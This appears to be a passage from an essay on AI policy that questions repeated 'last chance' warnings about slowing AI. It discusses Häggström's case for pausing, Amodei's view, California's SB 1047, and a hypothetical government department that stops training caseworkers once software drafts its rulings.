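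People stop listening when they are repeatedly told that the decisive moment has arrived. In three and a half years they had heard that the time for limits had come, that California had forfeited the most promising opportunity, and that this was a critical moment. "I have heard this song since 2019," the Tech Trenches writer complains, noting that Amodei's November essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. All of these warnings may have been sensible. If each moment had a one-in-five chance of being decisive, most would pass without consequence. But if the warnings don't include those odds, listeners can't tell them from false alarms.

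Häggström argues that people who don't know where the danger lies should stop before they reach it. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where going a little slower does not make a driver safe. Stopping early avoids the need to identify the last chance to stop. But the argument would have been just as good in 2023, so it doesn't help identify when a campaign for stopping is most likely to succeed. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and people would have to wait longer for AI's benefits, including treatments for disease.

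There is less evidence so far that missed moments lead to fatalism. Supporters of SB 1047 kept working and got a weaker law, but Alberto took Trump's refusal to mean that no slowdown would happen. He may prove right about a coordinated slowdown, but Anthropic adopted its small waiting period that autumn without waiting for the president. Much of the harm probably comes from calling a chance the last one. Campaigners can ask a named person to take a specific step by a given date, and explain why it will be harder later, without claiming that everything depends on it.

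The choice of moments is itself a problem because all seven in the table mainly concern how companies build or release powerful AI, whereas gradual failure would happen largely through how people use it. The usual climate list is similarly narrow, since most of it comes from the history of one treaty. Newsom reasonably objected that SB 1047 took no account of whether a model was making critical decisions, though that was a poor reason to have no law at all.

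Suppose a government department must decide whether to keep training caseworkers now that software drafts all its rulings. An official who controls the budget could continue the training. If the department stops, the effect could last for decades, and the decision will become harder to reverse as experienced staff retire, leaving nobody to teach their replacements. If the department later took the work back without much trouble, it would know that the choice had not mattered. This decision probably wouldn't attract an open letter, but it gives clearer answers to the four questions than most of the events in the table do.
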